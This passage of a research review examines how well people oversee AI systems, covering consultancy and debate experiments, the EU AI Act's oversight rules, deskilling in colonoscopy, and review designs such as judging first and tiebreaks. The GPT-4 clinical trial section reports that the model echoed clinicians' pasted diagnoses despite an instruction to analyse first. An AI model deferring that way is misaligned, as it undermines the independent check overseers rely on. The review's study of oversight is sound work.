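| Always accepting the model's answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| People after questioning the model | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |

People corrected 72 of the model's 192 errors but rejected about 100 of its right answers, so they did slightly worse than if they had always accepted its answer. Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people checked. In 20 cases, the model's messages included an argument for the right answer. In 12 others, the participant had entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, people noticed a contradiction in the model's messages or worked out the answer from the information in them.

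Half of the participants first read arguments the AI had written for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did catch more of the model's errors, which matters most for oversight. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

### More research, more confidence

The second study gave people better conditions for checking. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for up to about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

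People with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. These averages limit what the catch rate could be but don't determine it. For example, if people rejected 10% of the AI's right answers, they must have caught 26% of its wrong ones to reach 74% overall. Rejecting the AI's correct answers cancelled out whatever accuracy people gained by researching its errors.

Doing their own research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what you already think. That is plausible, but some of the sources people found may themselves have been misleading. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign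 some people to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

Ten recruits worked without AI, though they were not randomly assigned to do so. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more than those in the other groups, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with four to six. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%.

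Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with a loss of independence. If the 106 people tended to follow the same AI, they also tended to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them would be little more accurate than one person's answer. The ten people who researched the questions separately could do better as a group, even though they were individually no more accurate on average.

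### Knowledge that the model lacked

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone, on factual exam questions and on reading comprehension. The researchers suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found little support for this on the factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6). The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 against 5.8). One would expect this if people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

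Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to ten of the 30 it gets wrong. If the person answers those ten and defers to the model on the rest, they get 80 right without evaluating any arguments. If a newer model gets 95 right and the person knows the answer to only one of the five it misses, the pair gets 96. The person's contribution shrinks as the model learns more, here from ten answers to one, even if they are as careful as before.

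The reanalysis uses the length of people's conversations to estimate what they already knew, but long conversations may only mean that a question was hard. On the reading questions, length and accuracy were unrelated. Prior knowledge therefore probably explains part of the earlier success on factual questions, but it doesn't explain the gain on reading comprehension.

The models in both of Recchia's studies date from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these and probably contradict themselves less, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch by questioning. But they may also give better explanations or provide sources that a judge can check. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

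### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

Debate did better than consultancy in the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues. When two AIs argued for opposite answers, people chose the right one 88% of the time. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference. Their most common mistake was to pick the wrong answer when the AI defending the right one had chosen weak quotations.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with a much stronger model and about 500 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological topic, such as US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and chose again. The single copy defended the true statement in some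 sessions and the false one in others. Some participants also discussed the debate in a group before making a final choice.

| | People | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion | Confidence, first and last (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 57, 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 58, 68 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 56, 71 |
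| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 63, 76 |

The rise in the debate group was the only statistically significant change in accuracy. In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, while confidence rose by 16 points. People apparently found the single adviser convincing whichever side it took.

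This is better evidence that debate can correct people than that it beats consultancy. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that the gap could be due to chance. Much of the gain came from people who began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate.

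The groups that mixed people and AI test whether AI participants displace human judgment during a discussion. Each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, without knowing whether they were people or AIs. Nine people switched to the right answer during the discussion and six to the wrong one. This small difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the AIs drew people into error. People in these groups ended up less accurate than those in the all-human groups, but they were already less accurate after the debate, before they talked with the AIs.

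Discussion among people didn't help either. It raised their confidence by about five points but left their accuracy almost unchanged. When Carro and colleagues instead combined three people's separate post-debate answers by majority vote, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% when they combined the same people's pre-debate answers.

People learned more from the debates than the weaker AI models did, but they were much less accurate judges, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models finished more than 20 points ahead of the people who judged the debates alone. The models had probably seen many of the facts in training, which would explain their head start. The researchers also wrote the statements, and no subject experts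 checked them.

### What is a judge's verdict worth?

The studies agree fairly well about single advisers. An AI that argues for one answer can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and people who question a mostly reliable AI do no better than if they had accepted its answers. The exception is Khan's experiment, where consultancy raised accuracy from 60% to 78%. Khan's judges knew that the quotations marked as genuine came from the story, while Carro's participants had only the AI's statements to rely on.

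Verified evidence may also explain why debate worked much better for Khan's judges (88%) than for Carro's (57.6%). Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, an AI defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. Other results are weaker still. In Recchia's first study, arguments for both sides helped only when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two opposing assessments of the same sentence, and these raters did no better than people without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong.

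A judge's accuracy matters a great deal once AI errors are rare. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a judge is equally accurate on the right and wrong ones.

| Judge's accuracy | AI errors flagged, out of 50 | Right answers flagged, out of 950 | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, as after Carro's debates | 29 | 399 | 7% |
| 88%, as after Khan's debates | 44 | 114 | 28% |

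If the judge's verdict replaced the AI's, accuracy would fall from 95% to 88% with the better judge and to 58% with the weaker one. The verdicts are more useful for choosing which answers to recheck. Among 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the better judge's verdicts would lead to 158 rechecks, which would include 44 of the errors. The weaker judge's would lead to 428 rechecks, which would include 29.

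The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human judge makes a mistake in carrying it out. Repeating a check, like adding reviewers, helps only if the mistakes vary. A judge who already believes the claim may make the same mistake in every round.

The experiments also don't compare oversight methods with consulting a frontier model that picked its own answer, the comparison that matters most for current systems. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than by consulting such a model. Carro's study doesn't make this comparison, because the researchers assigned the consultant its answer. Tests with AI judges suggest that oversight will get harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal,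 2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of four methods, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems in use rather than models in training. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

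Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system. The evidence suggests that awareness alone is not enough. Recchia's participants knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but still missed most of its errors. In flight simulations by Skitka and colleagues, teaching people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice events the automation had missed. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could train its staff about the bias without checking whether they catch more errors.

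For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions, including for certain police and border control uses. Both people start from the match the system proposed, so they may make the same mistake even when they work separately.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. So there is no record yet of how well overseers perform under these rules.

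### Can a human overseer make a flawed system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can do harm by assuming that people can do it, because this gives governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

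Suppose a welfare office buys a system that flags claims as fraudulent, and a caseworker has to approve each decision. If the caseworker approves nearly everything, the review does little to protect claimants. But the office can say that a person made the decision, and it can blame the caseworker when something goes wrong. Without the promise of human review, the office might not have been allowed to use the system.

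Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify the choice and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Others accept much of the evidence but think better rules could make oversight effective. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should expect overseers to fail and plan for it, as democracies do with officials, for example by requiring overseers to justify their decisions or decide collectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The caseworker may lack the first two if required to approve 200 claims a day without being able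 to see why the system flagged them.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it doesn't rely on overseers alone. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy. A person with the power to stop a system may be useful even if they miss most individual errors, because some failures are obvious once they start.

The experiments only partly support the first step of Green's argument. People caught 37.5% of the model's errors in Recchia's first study, which is far from reliable but better than having no check. Experiments on individual judges can't show whether the promise of human review leads governments to adopt worse systems. That would require comparing which systems agencies buy and abandon with and without a rule requiring human review.

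## Is it a loss if people do less when the AI is better?

When an AI makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, a drop in human effort could be a gain. People can spend the time on something else, like the engineer who stopped checking calculations to look at how the product was tested. They also introduce fewer errors, because people who check an AI sometimes overrule it when it is right.

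That damage can be large. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to spot lies with advice from an AI. They were right 76% of the time, but would have been right about 89% of the time if they had accepted every verdict, so they must have overruled at least 13 correct verdicts in every 100. As the title suggests, people were reluctant to accept that someone was lying even when the AI was confident. Some of that reluctance might be sensible outside a laboratory, since a false accusation can do more harm than an undetected lie.

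Professionals can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could consult a language model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

### What hundreds of experiments found

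*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) addresses the same question with a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. It covers only generative AI, and its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones. The table shows the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

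| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Measured effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.53 means that the typical person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two did alone. The 2026 figure for that comparison comes from only 171 effects, because most experiments didn't include a test of the AI by itself.

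In the 2024 analysis, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better. One set of experiments found both patterns. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

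In the newer analysis, AI help improved people's performance by a wide margin on tasks the AI did better, but not on tasks people did better. Experts who outperform an AI may therefore gain less from its help than the results with bird pictures suggest.

These averages support delegation, though they probably exaggerate the harm people do. Researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, so luck partly determines which one looks better, while a manager has to choose in advance. Leaving out eight unusual experiments also shrinks the 2026 loss from 0.35 to 0.20. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, an AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the loss may come more from that arrangement than from involving people at all. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as a defender of delegation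 would expect, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

People might also get better at using AI if they could learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that most experiments overlooked ways to help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. When participants received both feedback and the AI's explanations, the person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. In the model by Amin and colleagues, an AI that keeps improving always ends up doing better alone than with a person if people don't also get better at using it.

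### When one error costs a thousand times more

An average score can hide which errors remain. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI to prepare 10,000 prescriptions. The AI makes a minor error in 190 of them, such as a missing label, and each costs 10 dollars to fix. It sets a dangerous dose in ten, each causing 10,000 dollars of harm on average. A pharmacist who checks every prescription corrects 40 minor errors and four dangerous doses, but also introduces 150 minor errors by changing correct entries.

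| | With the pharmacist's check | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 300 | 190 |
| Dangerous doses | 6 | 10 |
| Prescriptions without an error | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| Cost of errors | 63,000 dollars | 101,900 dollars |

Dropping the check raises accuracy by about one percentage point but adds $38,900 to the cost of errors, so the chain should keep the check unless it costs more than $3.89 per prescription.

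The example assumes the pharmacist catches 40% of the dangerous doses and never causes one. If four of the pharmacist's own mistakes were dangerous, the check would do more harm than good. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and one dangerous dose in 1,000 prescriptions is rarer than any target in the baggage-screening experiment. Even when the stakes are high, justifying a human check requires measuring how many serious errors people catch and how many they cause.

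In a study by Berger and colleagues, one procedure raised overall accuracy but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. A person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person settled disagreements. Compared with showing people the AI's advice, this was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would do worse if mistakes on the cases the AI gets wrong were more than about three times as harmful as mistakes on the others.

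### The same mistake everywhere

If a hundred pharmacies rely on the same AI, they all share its blind spots, whereas a hundred pharmacists have different ones. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, AI researcher Allan Tucker worried that a biased AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

If every mistake does the same harm, 1,000 identical mistakes do as much harm as 1,000 different ones. But identical mistakes are worse when people rely on a second opinion. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, for unrelated reasons. Only one good applicant in 1,000 would be rejected by all three. If the lenders all used the same model and data, 100 in 1,000 would be.

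A single update can fix a shared mistake everywhere, but someone has to discover it first, and another copy of the model is unlikely to. Different models may not help much either, because they often err on the same cases. As in forecasting, a less accurate person can still help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that mixed people and AI models did better than either doctors or AI systems alone. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making systematically different errors.

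### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

Delegation is riskier if people can't take the work back. A hospital could lose an AI system suddenly, for example in a cyber-attack, and doctors would then have to do its work themselves. Doctors who no longer practise a task may also be worse at noticing when the AI gets it wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used it on some days and switched it off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The table covers about three months before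 the AI arrived and three months after.

| | Before the AI arrived | After, with the AI off | After, with the AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063). But these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

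All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall in detection. The centres also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, argued that the busier schedule might have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

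The results with the AI on also make the cause uncertain. Such tools usually raise detection in randomised trials, yet these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the AI than before they had it. The difference could be due to chance, to later patients having fewer adenomas, or to the doctors looking less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study didn't measure whether the doctors got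 better at anything else. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence that medical AI erodes skills. Two larger studies found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after the researchers took it away. Among the experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% before to 27.2% afterwards, though the uncertainty in that comparison allows for a fall of about five percentage points.

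The Norwegian study is also not a direct replication. When the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. In that case the problem would be closer to complacency than to a lost skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without AI did not decline over three years in a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide some loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that learning with AI improved trainees' later work, but they studied only six doctors.

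*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, raises a different worry. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and more large adenomas, in the group examined without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the AI would be improving the average while making the most harmful errors more common, as in the pharmacy example. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random. Although the researchers matched the two groups on known characteristics, more people with cancer may still have ended up in the rooms without AI.

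The colonoscopy studies therefore offer one uncertain sign that doctors' unaided performance drops during periods when they use AI, and little sign that the drop lasts. None of them tested how well doctors using an AI find the growths it misses, which is the skill that oversight depends on.

### Who marks the AI's answers?

The case for delegation assumes that the AI is more accurate, and someone has to establish that. Suppose experts label 1,000 scans to test an AI that is right about 900 of them. If they label every scan correctly without seeing the AI's answers, it scores 90%. If they see its answers first and accept 60 of its 100 errors, it scores 96%. Developers who train the next version on those labels will teach it the same 60 errors.

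Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of AI in colonoscopy often compare it with unaided examinations by doctors who also use the AI. If using it makes their unaided work worse, the comparison overstates the AI's benefit. In the Polish data, detection with the AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than on days when it was off, but 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced.

The 2026 meta-analysis has this problem itself. OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and an Anthropic model rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. The Anthropic model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors. They also checked samples of 30 papers themselves, but call this a sanity check.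 Even if a flawless checker found no errors in 30 papers, up to about a tenth of all the papers could still contain errors.

People can keep an AI's evaluation reliable without judging everything. Some tasks have results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a forecast event happens or a program crashes. For others, experts could label a small random sample without seeing the AI's answers. A sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate an error rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points. It is much less useful for rarer errors, because a dangerous mistake that occurs on average once in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

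### When each side is right

A human check is worth keeping when

harm from the errors it catches > harm from the errors it introduces + value of the reviewers' time elsewhere

In the pharmacy example, the pharmacist's check prevents $40,400 of harm and causes $1,500 of harm, so it is worth keeping unless the pharmacist could do something worth more than $38,900 in the same time.

Delegating to AI is probably right for tasks such as transcribing meetings. Most mistakes do about the same amount of harm, readers notice many of the serious ones, and anyone can check the recording. An organisation can also show that the reviewers' time goes to something useful. If it cuts that time instead, delegation has no second benefit to offset the errors that people used to catch.

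The case for keeping people involved is stronger in work like prescribing or lending, where a few mistakes do most of the harm, or where the same system makes decisions everywhere and years may pass before anyone notices a fault. But that case depends on people catching some of those mistakes. A check that misses nearly all of them costs money and may make everyone else less careful.

### Authority is a separate question

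Some people would keep a human decision-maker for the sake of legitimacy, even if the AI did better on every measure and the human never caught an error. A person who loses a benefit or goes to prison may be entitled to a decision from someone who can explain it, answer for it in court and lose their job over it. Berger and colleagues give accountability as one reason for keeping people involved, because an algorithm can't bear legal or ethical responsibility.

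The authority to make a decision and the job of catching errors in it can belong to different people. An auditor may find errors without the power to change a decision, and a minister may be responsible for thousands of decisions without reading any of them. The phrase "human in the loop" blurs this difference. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the phrase as too vague to mean much, and describes widespread online claims that a human in the loop automatically provides oversight and improves performance.

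Evidence that people make an AI less accurate therefore doesn't defeat the argument from legitimacy, but it does show how much accuracy is lost by acting on that argument. In the lie-detection experiment, giving people the final say led to about 13 fewer correct verdicts in every 100. A society might accept that loss in a criminal trial but not in a spam filter. It could also reduce the loss by having people set the rules, hear appeals and decide whether to keep using the system, while the AI handles routine cases.

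Legitimacy does require that the responsible person can understand a decision and refuse it, so the overloaded welfare caseworker has authority only on paper.

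## Which arrangements keep human judgment independent, and what do they cost?

The simplest way to stop an AI's answer from influencing reviewers is to hide it until they have recorded their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI got this right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after answering themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

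| Picked the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion held back (three designs) | 57% | 27% |

Holding the suggestion back more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people avoided, and overall accuracy stayed the same. But on meals the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no reliable differences among them, so the result is not evidence for judging first in particular. Participants found these designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted the AI, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

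### Judging first in medicine

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested only the effect of judging before seeing the AI's flags. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each X-ray for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The study had so few radiologists that these differences could be due to chance. Judging first took no longer on average, but the radiologists then changed only 5% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, although it was more accurate than they were.

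In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who made their own diagnosis before seeing advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice along with the case, and better at telling right advice from wrong. The physicians were thinking aloud for the researchers, which may have made them consider the advice more carefully than they would at work.

A trial with GPT-4 found no clear overall advantage to having clinicians answer before or after seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 clinicians. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% on average, those who answered first scored 82%, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis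 and next steps than those who answered first. These scores combine cases where GPT-4 was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how often clinicians caught its errors.

The trial also showed that the AI can copy the person. Clinicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the chat along with the case. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes the instruction telling the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's. In 48% of the sampled cases, the AI's own list still included all three of the clinician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen any diagnoses. A hospital could prevent the copying by giving the AI only the case.

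In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people answered first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who had not answered first. The paper suggests that such targeted arguments may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

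Teams face a similar trade-off over when to receive an algorithm's advice. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* found that teams given the advice early performed better but put less effort into working out the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made them perform worse.

### Keeping the first answers

Having people judge before they see the AI's estimate protects a group only if the group uses those first answers. In the earlier example of 25 people, moving halfway towards the AI's estimate raised the error variance of the group's average from 0.04 to 0.26. If the group instead averages the first answers with the AI's estimate as a 26th, the variance is 1/26, or about 0.038, which is slightly lower than without the AI.

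Keeping reviewers' first and final answers also lets an organisation measure how far the AI sways them, including how often they abandon correct answers after seeing the AI's. But reviewers who know that the AI's answer is coming might put little thought into their first one. The organisation could discourage this by scoring the first answers as well as the final ones.

### Letting a second person break the tie

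Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI separately judge each case, and a second person settles any disagreement. Neither person sees the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues used recorded judgments from their ten datasets to calculate what the procedure would have produced for every possible pair of people; they did not test it with live participants. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

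It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with an AI that explained its advice, and worse in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so as tiebreakers they were little better than chance.

The extra work falls to the second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases (a table in the paper gives 20% for one dataset). Even so, *The hybrid confirmation tree* found that the procedure used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a three-person majority vote and was up to ten points more accurate.

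An organisation can also have its most accurate people settle disagreements. When the most accurate third did this, decisions on cases that began with someone from the least accurate third were 17 points more accurate than if that person had just received AI advice.

But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received advice directly kept their correct answers 80% of the time.

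Those people were mostly being stubborn. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they accepted its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers agreed with it 71% of the time. Stubbornness lowers average accuracy when the AI is usually right, but it keeps the catch rate higher.

### Why accuracy and error-catching pull apart

The tiebreak can be worked out on paper. Let h be each person's accuracy and a the AI's, and suppose that all their errors are unrelated. The procedure is right when the first person and the AI are both right, when the AI is wrong but both people are right, or when the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right:

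accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

With h = 0.7 and a = 0.85, this gives 0.595 + 0.0735 + 0.1785, or about 0.85, practically the same as the AI alone. But when the AI is wrong, the procedure gets the right answer only if both people are right, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, compared with 70% for one person working alone.

In 1,000 such cases, the first person and the AI disagree 360 times, and the AI is right in 255 of them. Even when both people contradict the AI, it is right slightly more than half the time (about 77 times out of 150). A rule designed only to maximise accuracy would therefore side with the AI in every disagreement and catch none of the AI's errors. An AI that is right 99% of the time would be right in about 95% of the cases where both people contradicted it. Such a rule therefore gives human objections less weight as the AI improves, even when those objections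 are the only sign of an error.

An organisation could instead send every disagreement to someone who investigates it, for example by checking the original documents or rerunning an analysis. The table compares this with the other options for 1,000 cases, 150 of which the AI gets wrong, assuming that investigators reach the right answer 95% of the time and take ten times as long as a first judgment.

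| | AI alone | One person alone | Tiebreak | Investigate disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 850 | 700 | 847 | 937 |
| AI errors corrected, out of 150 | 0 | 105 | 74 | 100 |
| Right AI answers overturned, out of 850 | 0 | 255 | 77 | 13 |
| Human work, in first judgments | 0 | 1,000 | 1,360 | 4,600 |

Investigating disagreements corrects more of the AI's errors than the tiebreak and overturns far fewer of its right answers, but takes more than three times as much work. The extra work is worthwhile only if the investigators are accurate. Recchia's freelancers, who researched each question after seeing the AI's answer, were right only about 74% of the time. At that accuracy, investigating every disagreement would produce 861 correct decisions and fix 78 AI errors, barely better than the tiebreak.

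Investigation also misses the 45 errors that the first person shares with the AI, because the two agree on those cases. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3 instead of zero, they would share about 94 of the 150 errors, and investigators would never see them. An organisation that relies on disagreement to find errors therefore needs to keep the first judgment independent.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

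Independent reviewers can still miss rare errors. Airport screeners have the same problem, since few passengers carry bombs. Many airports use threat image projection, which occasionally adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn whether they spotted it, and the airport gets a record of how well they detect threats. The method can also be used when people work with automation. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration with the CTX 5000, a scanner that detects explosives automatically.

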